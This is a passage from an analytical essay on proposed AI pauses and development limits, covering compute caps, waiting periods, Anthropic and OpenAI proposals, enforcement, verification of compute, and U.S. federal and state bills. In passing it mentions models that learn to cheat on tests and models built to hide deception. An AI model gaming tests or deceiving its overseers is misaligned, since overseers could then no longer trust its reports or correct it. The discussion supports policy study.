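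The lower court had doubted that the two moratoria were truly temporary, because neither had a fixed end date, but the Supreme Court analysed them as temporary. It counted only the 32 months before April 1984, because a court order against the plan caused the later delay.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, counted the ban as lasting almost six years. He argued that the agency was responsible for the whole period because the court had blocked the plan for violating environmental standards that the agency administered. He also called the line between temporary and permanent "tenuous". In an earlier case, *Lucas*, the Court had treated a South Carolina building ban as permanent although it lasted less than two years, a third as long as this "temporary" one.

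Rehnquist's count is closer to what the owners lost, since they could not build in 1985 whether the agency or a judge was responsible. The same is true of an AI pause that continues because a court has blocked the rules that would replace it. But his comparison with *Lucas* does not eliminate the distinction between temporary and permanent bans. Owners had no reason to expect South Carolina's ban to end when it passed, while the Tahoe agency was at least working on a plan.

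The decision concerns compensation for land, so it would not settle whether a law is an AI pause. Its reasoning would also apply poorly to AI, because chips and unfinished models age quickly, while land can sit idle for 32 months and keep most of its value. But companies under a partial pause could still use their chips to train smaller models and serve customers, so they would struggle to show that they had lost all economic use of the chips.

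Several states limit how long a local building moratorium may last. The limits the justices cited range from six months in Colorado and New Jersey to three years in Michigan. Congress could set a similar maximum for an AI pause and require a new vote to extend the pause past it.

### A halt that might last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, wants a much longer stop and a much stricter exit condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a plan in which governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They would later use it to impose a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems.

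The Halt would last until the field had "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". Barnett and Scher think this could take decades of research. They argue that AI companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people while barely understanding how those systems work, and that the most likely result is human extinction. Anyone who accepts that forecast has good reason to let the stop continue by default, because the harm from ending it too early could be irreversible.

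The plan lists slower benefits from AI as a drawback, rates the danger of locking in a bad political order as moderate, and says the Halt is not a complete strategy. It also argues that governments should be able to agree on the Off Switch without agreeing that a Halt is necessary. That is plausible for monitoring chips and preparing for emergencies, but a government might be more reluctant to help build the power to stop AI worldwide before it knew who could restart development.

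One objection is that the Halt, though worded as temporary, could be permanent in practice because nobody may ever meet its exit condition. Engineers usually gain confidence in a machine by testing it, finding faults and trying again, but they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone, as the first uncontrolled superintelligence might. Tests on weaker systems might not predict how a much stronger one behaves, and a committed sceptic could reject any amount of evidence from them.

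Supporters can reply that difficult does not mean impossible. Barnett and Scher present the Halt as a way to create the conditions for a more mature field to develop the technology cautiously later, not as a permanent ban. Supporters could add that if researchers never find a way to make superintelligence safe, the world should never build it. But that argument defends a ban in those circumstances, and people who agree to a pause may not have agreed to that.

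The objection is strongest if the Halt prevents the research needed to end it. Suppose scientists must understand how frontier models reach their decisions before anyone may build more advanced ones. They would need access to capable models, enough chips to study them and permission to run experiments. A halt that removed all of these would make its own condition nearly impossible to meet. Researchers would have a real chance of meeting it if they could keep studying existing models under supervision, though some might argue that only stronger models reveal the most serious dangers.

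A treaty could make the condition for ending a stop easier to judge by specifying who decides and what evidence they need, and by requiring them to publish their reasons every few years. For example, an international panel could judge whether researchers can reliably detect deception in models built to hide it. Governments could then check the research's progress before deciding whether to stay in the agreement. A review date does not guarantee a decision to resume, as the whaling commission's promised assessment shows.

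Critics also call much weaker stops bans. Daniel Castro, president of the technology-policy think tank ITIF, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill by saying that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). "Banning" overstates what the bill's pause does, because Congress and the president could meet its exit condition by opening a department and having it write rules. No government can meet the Halt's exit condition simply by deciding to, because researchers might work for decades without achieving the required confidence.

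## How much a partial restriction slows development

A two-year stop can delay AI by much less than two years, because developers keep making progress on work the law doesn't restrict and may partly catch up after the stop ends. Estimating the slowdown requires comparing progress under the law with the baseline, which is the progress developers would have made without it. Nobody can observe the baseline once the law is in force, so every estimate contains a forecast. The worked examples below use round numbers for illustration and are not predictions about any bill.

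A restriction can lower the rate of progress or cause a single fixed delay. If a law halves the rate, developers fall further behind the baseline every month, whereas if it only delays one model by six weeks, the gap stays at six weeks. That delay is about 12 per cent of a year but only 2 per cent of five years, so a slowdown given as a percentage means little unless the period is also stated.

### A cap on training compute

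Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold every year, and researchers improve their methods enough each year to get the same ability from a third of the operations. Effective compute, which combines the two, grows 15-fold a year. If a law then caps training runs at their current size, only the methods improve, and effective compute grows threefold a year.

Progress does not fall to a fifth, because these quantities grow by multiplication. The fair comparison is between logarithms, which measure how often a quantity doubles:

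ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41

Progress continues at about 41 per cent of its former rate, so a gain that used to take one year takes almost two and a half. The result is almost the same using the estimates from the section on coverage, in which the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve nearly threefold a year.

If methods improve sixfold a year, with or without the cap, the figure is higher:

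ln 6 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.53

The two results fall on either side of half the baseline, the threshold in the effect test above. The share is exactly half when methods improve as fast as compute grows. Whether a cap passes the test therefore depends on how fast methods improve relative to compute growth, which researchers know only roughly.

Both calculations assume that methods improve as fast under the cap as they would have without it. That may be wrong, because some methods are useful only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the improvements of 2012 to 2023 cut the compute needed to train small models by a factor of less than 100. An earlier estimate put the overall reduction at 22,000-fold, and the paper attributes much of the difference to methods whose advantage grows with scale. If future methods are similar, a cap would slow their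 development too.

The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. A cap on single runs leaves developers with all their chips, and they could use the spare ones for more experiments, which might improve methods faster than before.

| Yearly improvement in methods without the cap | Under the cap | Progress as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 26% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 41% |
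| 6-fold | 6-fold | 53% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 66% |

The baseline for compute is also uncertain. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was only slightly larger than the largest of February 2025. If no developer secretly trained anything larger, a cap imposed in February 2025 would have barely slowed development by this measure. Effective compute also leaves out the gains a model makes by working longer on each question.

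A cap set below today's largest runs has another effect. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Under a cap at 10^25, methods would have to improve 50-fold before a new model could match one that people already use:

ln 50 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years

At a sixfold improvement per year, this would take about 2.2 years. Until then, the most capable models would be those built before the law. Developers could shorten the period by distilling their old large models into small ones, if the law allowed it.

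### A waiting period between models

A law that makes a company wait two weeks before releasing each new model delays the releases but doesn't make them less frequent, as long as the company works on the next model during the wait. A company that finishes a model every eight weeks would release in weeks 10, 18 and 26 instead of weeks 8, 16 and 24.

If all work on the next model must stop during the wait, each cycle takes ten weeks. The company then runs at 80 per cent of its former rate. In general:

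share of the former rate = development time ÷ (development time + wait)

| Development time per model | 2-week wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 80% | 48% | 38% |
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |

The same wait slows a fast developer more than a slow one. The table counts every model as an equal improvement, but a company that can finish fewer models would probably put more into each.

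A milder rule lets research continue but forbids researchers to use the newest model for it. They fall back on the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then:

time lost per model = wait × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, a 14-day wait sets the company back about two days. The loss rises to seven days if the model doubles the speed of research, and to almost 13 if it makes research ten times faster. Such a rule therefore slows development only slightly while people do most of the research, but nearly stops it during the wait once AI does almost all of the work.

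### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for limiting AI development. Anthropic also announced that it was delaying the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues and that the company will wait longer if its safety work falls short in January.

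Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the pause postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

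Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can release its next flagship model six weeks late and lose ground to a competitor, while its researchers lose very little time because they still have their chips and current models. Two to three days is about 6 per cent of six weeks, so other work makes up for nearly all of the delay in this simulation. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day result is slightly too low. The result depends on how much future progress comes from pre-training, which outsiders cannot measure well.

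Only Anthropic knew its original schedule, which makes the baseline hard to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have switched its chips to further training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the run begin.

The same blogger found some evidence in Anthropic's favour. In its stock-market listing filing on 26 October, the company had already told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone training it had actually planned, but the filing doesn't show how much research it gave up.

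Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research during that time. This is the milder type of waiting period, because researchers can still build the successor with older models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

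Anthropic's staffing changes may slow its work too. Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 will follow, including people who led work on capabilities. Some of what they learn could also make models more useful, so the loss to capability research is hard to estimate.

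### Amodei's legal speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt.

The proposal doesn't need to define recursive self-improvement, the term that made Khanna's bill so hard to interpret. Amodei places AI help with research on a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without people, and the wait would apply to all of it. The difficulty is instead in defining "significantly". If a company improved its model by a few per cent every month, it might be that no single version would count, even though the twelfth would be far better than the first.

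Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. A law that covered only large jumps in ability would presumably cause shorter delays. Lifland supports the wait and wants it to be longer.

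Amodei also proposes that authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on compute, while Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can calculate the slowdown. The rule might not slow a company at all if its safety work kept up, but could stop it indefinitely if that work fell behind.

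### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would adjust the limits as safety techniques improve and people's abilities develop. Companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed an agreed threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

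A ceiling slows nothing until a developer reaches it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the ceiling is at 100 times today's effective compute, which grows 15-fold a year. Developers reach it after about 20 months:

ln 100 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.7 years

Progress continues at the baseline rate until developers reach the ceiling, then stops unless someone raises it. A ceiling ten times higher delays the stop by only ten months. A ceiling could therefore act as a strict pause that starts late, or have no effect because nobody reaches it. OpenAI gave no figure that would distinguish these cases.

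OpenAI would base its thresholds on *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of eight is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so lower is better. The measure suits pre-training. But according to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at mathematics or hacking, so the other tests would have to cover those gains.

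### Companies that don't comply

The date of the next frontier model depends on the fastest developer. If four companies are level and three obey a cap, the average company slows down a great deal, but the fourth may still produce the next frontier model on the original date. Amodei makes a related argument for compulsory rules. According to Diario TI's summary, he argues that a single company that ignores safety could endanger the public. Penalties such as the prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill would make a large American company unlikely to break the rules openly.

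A company is more likely to interpret the rule loosely. Under the 14-day wait, for example, staff are allowed to use the new model for safety research. If they ask it to find out why training sometimes makes a model cheat on tests, the answer may also help them make the next model better at programming. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research. If a company relabelled half of its capability research as safety work, it would avoid about half of the delay.

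Reports to a regulator can also become a formality. Mowshowitz worries that any company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and conveys little. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeping another as its real policy. Independent audits help only if the auditors can reject a report.

Large breaches would be hard to keep secret, though. Frontier training involves many employees, and some of them already campaign for slower development. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post expected that someone would expose Anthropic if it raced ahead while claiming to pause. That is plausible for a secret training run, but less so when the rule depends on a vague boundary between two kinds of research, because employees might honestly disagree about whether anyone had broken the rule.

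### Development abroad

A national law can also lose its effect if foreign developers overtake the companies that obey it. Amodei wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a cap holds American companies to 41 per cent of their former rate while Chinese companies continue at full speed:

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − 0.41)

A lead of 6 to 12 months would last about 10 to 20 months. After that, the most capable model would be Chinese, and the American cap would no longer slow the frontier. On these assumptions, a national law can delay the world's frontier by at most the country's lead, however strict the law is or however long it lasts. If American development continued at 80 per cent of its former rate, the lead would last two and a half to five years, but the greatest possible delay would still be 6 to 12 months.

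The weakest assumption is that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's progress. Chinese companies have learned from American models, partly through distillation, and might slow down once they had nothing better to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres. If these measures slowed Chinese developers too, the American lead would last longer.

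Lifland instead concludes from the short lead that a purely American slowdown cannot gain enough time, because he thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. This plan depends on China responding to a pause by negotiating. China might instead use the time to catch up, although a pause of a few months would risk only part of the lead.

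American companies could also move their own work abroad. China's ban on Bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing can move. China did nearly half of the world's mining before the government shut the industry down in mid-2021, and the Bitcoin network's computing power then fell by about half. It had recovered by the end of the year, as miners shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Some miners stayed in China, where the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance later estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was taking place in January 2022.

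Frontier training would be slower to move abroad than cryptocurrency mining. A miner can run a few machines in a shipping container, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, a great deal of electricity and skilled staff. Congress could also forbid American companies to train covered models anywhere and refuse export licences for their chips. A company could escape the training ban only by becoming a foreign company, which would be hard for one with defence contracts and American shareholders. Renting existing foreign data centres would be quicker, if the law allowed it.

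### Catching up after the stop

If the cap on training compute lasts two years, effective compute grows ninefold instead of 225-fold (15 × 15). The remaining factor of 25 comes entirely from training compute that developers were not allowed to use. If they kept buying chips to serve customers, they would build up the "compute overhang" discussed in the 2023 debate. They could then start a run 25 times as large on the day the cap ended and be back on the baseline within months.

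If they recovered nothing, they would stay about 14 months behind:

2 years × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.2 years

The lasting delay from a two-year cap is therefore somewhere between almost nothing and 14 months. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this makes a pause a mistake. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he objects that progress would resume from a worse position, because rivals would be closer and a sudden jump in ability would leave less time to test each step. He is more open to pacing, which would spread progress out, but admits that nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice.

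Some evidence suggests that the jump would be smaller than 25-fold. The largest known runs have recently stopped growing even though companies kept adding chips, which suggests that developers don't automatically put every available chip into one run. Training at 25 times the previous size would also expose faults that hadn't appeared at smaller scales. And investors might fund fewer new chips during a stop because they would expect a smaller return.

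Researchers could also accumulate ideas during the cap, which is less expensive than accumulating chips. They could spend the two years testing methods on small models, then apply the best ones together afterwards. The calculation already includes a threefold improvement per year during the cap, so these ideas add to the jump only if some of them work solely in large models. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such methods matter a great deal, but researchers would first have to find them without large training runs.

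Lawmakers could prevent most of the jump by raising the cap in steps. If they let it rise fivefold a year from its old level, developers would stay 14 months behind while the schedule applied. This would make the pause a longer restriction, which companies expecting a full restart would surely oppose.

The stop would still have some value even if development fully recovered. The world would have had weaker models for two years than it otherwise would, and regulators and safety researchers could have used that time. Amodei gave the same reason in September for wanting more time, and added that progress "will still seem fast". The value of those two years depends on what people do with them, which the slowdown figure doesn't measure.

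### What inspectors could verify

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the tools for enforcing a worldwide stop. Governments would track advanced chips, concentrate them in registered data centres, monitor those sites and check what the chips compute. They would also control chip factories, inspect AI companies and keep model weights and important methods from spreading.

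With existing technology, inspectors can count chips, read electricity meters and compare a manufacturer's sales with a customer's records. It is harder to prove what a chip has computed without seeing the owner's secrets, and the hardware and software for doing so are still at an early stage.

A lower cap makes secret violations harder for inspectors to find. With the chips from the earlier examples, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Around 800 chips could do that in a year, drawing roughly 1.1 megawatts, about what a mid-sized commercial building might use. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40,000 chips for a year and 56 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide. A low cap prevents more training, but enforcing it depends heavily on tracking individual chips. Inspectors could police a high cap largely by watching big data centres.

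To check compliance with a waiting period, inspectors would need records of what staff asked the new model to do. An evaluator inside the company could read samples of these records and question the researchers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not provided all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

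InfoCom reports that OpenAI's perplexity values come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator could measure perplexity itself by keeping a secret collection of new texts and running every company's model on it. Companies divide text into fragments differently, so the regulator would have to score each model per character instead of per fragment. It would also need access to each model before release, perhaps during training.

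Verification has to be fast as well as accurate. Under the assumptions used for Oracle's Abilene campus, its six buildings could perform 10^25 operations in about 16 hours. Monthly inspections would reveal an illegal run only after the model existed, when someone could already have copied its weights. A court could fine or dissolve the company but could not be sure of recovering every copy. Enforcing a cap at sites of that size would require continuous monitoring or chips that cannot start a large run without permission.

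## Comparing the current bills

Of the federal proposals described so far, only the temporary stop in the Sanders and Casar bill meets all four tests for a pause. The permanent ban in the same bill meets none of them at the start. One label for the whole bill would fit only one of these parts, so it is better to compare individual stops than whole bills.

### How to read a bill

1. Find the latest text and note its date.
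2. List every clause that forbids or delays a step of AI development, or lets an official do so. Give each clause its own entry.
3. For each entry, record the activity, the systems and developers covered, the trigger, the exit condition, the territory and the penalty.
4. Estimate how much the stop would slow development, and over what period.
5. Apply the prohibition, frontier, effect and label tests.

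Press summaries are a poor substitute for the latest bill text. The sponsors' release on the Sanders and Casar pause omits the "fully staffed" condition for ending it, which The Standard reported for the House bill. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), which links to the bill on Sanders's website, gives the same condition. Both versions therefore probably contain it, and a reader who relied on the release would expect the pause to end earlier than the bills allow.

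Stan also describes superintelligence as a system that beats people in most "domains or tasks", while the release mentions only domains. Adding "or tasks" could matter in court. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains and 1,000 tasks, and 600 of the tasks involve writing or code. A model that excels only at those 600 would beat people at most tasks but perhaps in only three domains.

The Sanders and Casar bill needs at least four entries: the ban, the pause, the ban on precursor abilities and the approval requirement that follows the pause. The precursor clause is easy to miss because the release mentions its effect on self-improving AI only in a quotation from Casar. But he stressed on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It is also unclear how strict the clause is, partly because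 the sponsors' summary, according to Stan, treats self-modification as a warning sign, which is weaker than a ban.

Some bills have no entries. Whitesides's monitoring bill would collect figures on automated research but forbid nothing, so it is excluded at the second step. If a bill's text is unpublished, as Khanna's is, leaving a box empty is better than guessing.

### The federal proposals side by side

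The table shows the bills as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out the Sanders and Casar bill's approval requirement, which would start only after the pause.

| Provision | What it stops | What starts it | What ends it | Heaviest penalty | Prohibition test | Frontier test | Effect test | Label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar: ban | developing or deploying superintelligence | enactment | nothing | dissolution; 20 years in prison | no | no | not at first | no |
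| Sanders and Casar: pause | training or changing models above 10^25 operations; deploying unreleased ones | enactment | department has staff and rules | dissolution; 20 years in prison | yes | yes, probably for two years or more | yes, while it lasts | yes |
| Sanders and Casar: precursor ban | AI with certain dangerous abilities | enactment | nothing | dissolution; 20 years in prison | no | depends on the wording | depends on the wording | no |
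| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | building or upgrading AI data centres | enactment | later laws that meet its conditions | no fine or prison term | no | no | not at first | yes, if "moratorium" counts |
| Human Control Over AI Act | self-improving AI | enactment | safeguards exist and an agency approves | | depends on the definition | no | perhaps later | no |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | releasing models above 10^26 operations | enactment | developer takes part in testing | at least $1 million a day | no, except perhaps at the start | no | no | no |
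| S. 5061 | releasing a frontier model | each planned release | 21 days after the handover to the NSA | at least $100,000 a day | no | no | no | no |
| FRONTIER Act | one developer's model | an order, on a finding of danger | the order expires | $10 million per violation per day; prosecution | only under an order | no | no | no |
| AI Kill Switch Act | running one company's model | an order, after an incident | the secretary or a court lifts the order | up to $20 million a day | doubtful, even under an order | no | no | no |

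The table has no column for territory because the available summaries rarely explain whether a halt would apply to an American company's work abroad. This matters most for the Sanders and Casar pause, because the obvious way around it would be to rent chips in other countries.

The pause passes the frontier test because its threshold is low. With methods improving three- to sixfold a year, it would take roughly two to four years before a new model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could match Grok 4. The earlier estimates put the pause at nine months to five years, so for most of that time nobody could train a model that beat the existing ones. This result is uncertain because the secretary might be able to raise the threshold, and a company might still be able to improve a released model's tools without "modifying" the model.

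Three other provisions pass or might pass one test. The data-centre moratorium passes by its label, Khanna's ban passes if companies are about to do what it forbids, and the FRONTIER Act passes while an order is in force. The precursor ban can't be classified until its wording is clear. On an ordinary reading, the superintelligence ban, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 5061 and the Kill Switch Act pass none of the tests.

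The FRONTIER Act's orders show why the fourth step needs a time period and a comparison with other companies. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one. If the commerce secretary signed the final order on the last day of the provisional one, a developer would be stopped for 135 days. This is a long time for the developer, but if its nearest rival is two months behind, the frontier would be delayed by about two months at most.

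Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. None of these changes would add a stop, so the Act's row in the table would not change unless Trahan also alters the power to suspend models.

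### Three hard cases

The data-centre bill narrowly fails the prohibition test, which requires a date or event that ends the stop. The official title in the U.S. Senate text describes a moratorium "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". That event is a new law, which can end any prohibition. If that were enough to pass the test, drafters could turn any ban into a pause by adding "until Congress decides otherwise".

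A supporter could point out that the bill, unlike an ordinary ban, sets out what Congress should do next. That is a real political difference, but those instructions don't bind anyone. The congress.wiki summary of the bill is also inconsistent, using "moratorium" in one sentence and "immediate ban" in another.

Khanna's ban on self-improving AI could fall almost anywhere in the table, depending on how the bill defines self-improvement. A definition that covers AI coding help would make it a pause from the day it passed, while one limited to the closed loop would stop nothing at first. If companies also had to wait for the agency to start issuing licences, the bill might be stricter than the Sanders and Casar pause. Khanna could prevent that by adding a sentence that lets existing work continue until licensing begins.

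The tests identify pauses and do not measure severity. A permanent ban on superintelligence, backed by prison terms, passes none of them, while a short halt to training can pass all four. The ban fails the prohibition test because it never ends, and the frontier test because developers can still improve on today's best model. The frontier result would change if models improved until the best legal one was just short of superintelligence, because the ban would then forbid the next one and stop progress at the frontier.

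The AI Risk Evaluation Act has a smaller version of this timing problem. If its ban took effect before the testing programme opened, the Act would be a pause on releases.

### State laws that can't stop a model

The procedure is worth testing on state laws that few people would call pauses, because it would be useless if it classified every AI law as a pause.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It does not let officials block training or a release. Developers can publish the report on the same day as the model, so the law imposes no waiting period.

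SB 53 doesn't require companies to promise to pause, but it allows California to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. If a company included a promise to pause in its framework, California could therefore fine it for continuing. However, the company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and a fine of that size would mean little to a company with billions in revenue.

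New York's RAISE Act shows why comparisons should use the latest text. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks, incident reports and registration with the state. A comparison based on the June text would wrongly credit New York with the power to stop releases.

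The classification of Illinois's SB 315 also depends on whether any clause lets an official or a court hold back a model. The bill would belong with the California and New York laws if it only required developers to publish, report or hire an auditor, but would be closer to the FRONTIER Act if it included a power to block a release until the developer fixed a fault.

We also have a little evidence about the effects of SB 53. Companies kept training and releasing frontier models in 2026 while it was in force, and the pauses they took were voluntary. We can't observe what they would have done without the law, but nothing suggests that it delayed them much.

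### SB 1047: "ban" and "weak regulation"

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how differently people can describe the same bill. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander reported that people on Twitter said an early version would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. He read the same version as "weak, carefully-directed regulation".

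Alexander's summary explains much of the disagreement. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or equally capable ones, none of which existed at the time. Developers would have had to protect these models from theft, be able to shut them down, and test whether the models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or cause over $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Alexander guessed that the tests would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of training.

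Critics argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would ban open-source models, because a company can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Alexander replied that the requirement covered only copies in the developer's possession. He admitted that the wording was a little ambiguous, and relied on the magazine Asterisk, which had checked with the state senator's office. He also accepted that the bill would eventually make some open-source releases impossible, once models could do serious harm and anyone could remove their safety training. The critics were therefore wrong about the bill's immediate effect but partly right about later models.

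The early version also contained something close to a conditional pause. A developer could not start training a covered model "if there remains an unreasonable risk" that its hazardous abilities could cause critical harm. Alexander thought this made less sense than the rest of the bill, because a developer can test a model only after training it.

Under the procedure, that clause gets its own entry:

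- activity: starting to train a model
- systems: above 10^26 operations, or equally capable
- trigger: an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the developer judges first
- exit condition: the risk is no longer unreasonable

On the day it took effect, the clause would have stopped only developers planning a dangerous training run. Later, it might have stopped one developer for years. The term "ban" fits that possible result, while "weak regulation" fits what most developers would have had to do in the first year. Lawmakers later changed the prohibition. The final text let developers train and test a model but forbade them to use or release it if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so criticism in September 2024 that quoted the early clause would have been out of date.

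This is weak evidence about the debate as a whole, because it relies on a supporter's account of what critics said. Alexander accepted several objections as reasonable and credited one to Jessica Taylor, who doubted that developers could prove a model safe, but he didn't name the people who called the bill a ban. Newsom's objection was about the bill's coverage, not about a pause. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

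### A profile or a single score?

A *profile* lists what a stop does under each criterion, as the table does. A *score* combines the criteria into one number, which makes it easier to rank dozens of bills or report a result in a headline. However, whoever weights the criteria can do so in a way that puts a preferred bill first.

Suppose two bills get marks from 1 to 3. Bill X has 3 for scope and 1 for duration, because it stops all frontier training for two months. Bill Y has 1 for scope and 3 for duration, because it permanently bans a narrow kind of experiment. With a weight of 0.6 on scope and 0.4 on duration, X wins:

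X: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

Y: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

With the weights swapped, Y scores 2.2 and X scores 1.8, and with equal weights they tie at 2. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and there is no neutral way to decide whether scope matters more than duration. People who fear a disaster next year will care about scope, but duration will matter to those who expect the danger in 2035.

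The marks cause a similar problem because the step from two months to two years adds as much to the score as the step from two years to forever. If a scorer gives a permanent stop 5 instead of 3, Y gets 2.6 and beats X even with the original weights.

High marks can also hide a fatal weakness in a bill's overall score. A bill might get 3 for scope, 3 for duration and 0 for its trigger because no official will ever use the trigger. It would average 2, the same as a bill with 2 for everything, but it would never stop anyone. Multiplying the marks would give this bill a zero, but the scorer would still have to forecast how likely officials are to act, and a small error in that forecast could move the bill from near the top of the list to the bottom.

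Scoring whole bills instead of separate stops makes the comparison less accurate. If the Sanders and Casar pause scores 3 for scope and 2 for duration, and the bill's superintelligence ban scores 1 and 3, taking the best mark for each criterion gives the bill 3 and 3. Those marks describe a permanent halt to all frontier training, which neither part of the bill would impose. Averaging the marks gives 2 for scope and 2.5 for duration, which doesn't describe either part.

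Some rankings don't depend on the weights. The Sanders and Casar pause stops more activities than the 21-day wait in S. 5061, would almost certainly last longer, and has heavier penalties, so it ranks higher under any positive weights on those three criteria. The ranking of the pause and the superintelligence ban does depend on the weights, because the pause covers far more models but the ban lasts longer. A fair score would need a range showing how the ranking changes under different weights, which would make it nearly as complicated as a profile.

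Profiles have a cost too. Readers have to do the weighing themselves, and a table with nine columns is hard to use in a news report or a short briefing. A sentence can hold most of what matters, though:

- *Sanders and Casar pause:* a partial pause on models above 10^25 operations, from enactment until a new department has staff and rules, with prison terms for reckless violations.
- *FRONTIER Act:* a power to suspend one developer's model after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 135 days unless the secretary acts again.

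Each sentence makes it hard to confuse the two bills, though neither is a recommendation on how to vote. So a profile seems better for anyone deciding on a particular bill. A score is tolerable as a first filter for a long list if the scorer publishes the marks and weights.

### What the trackers record

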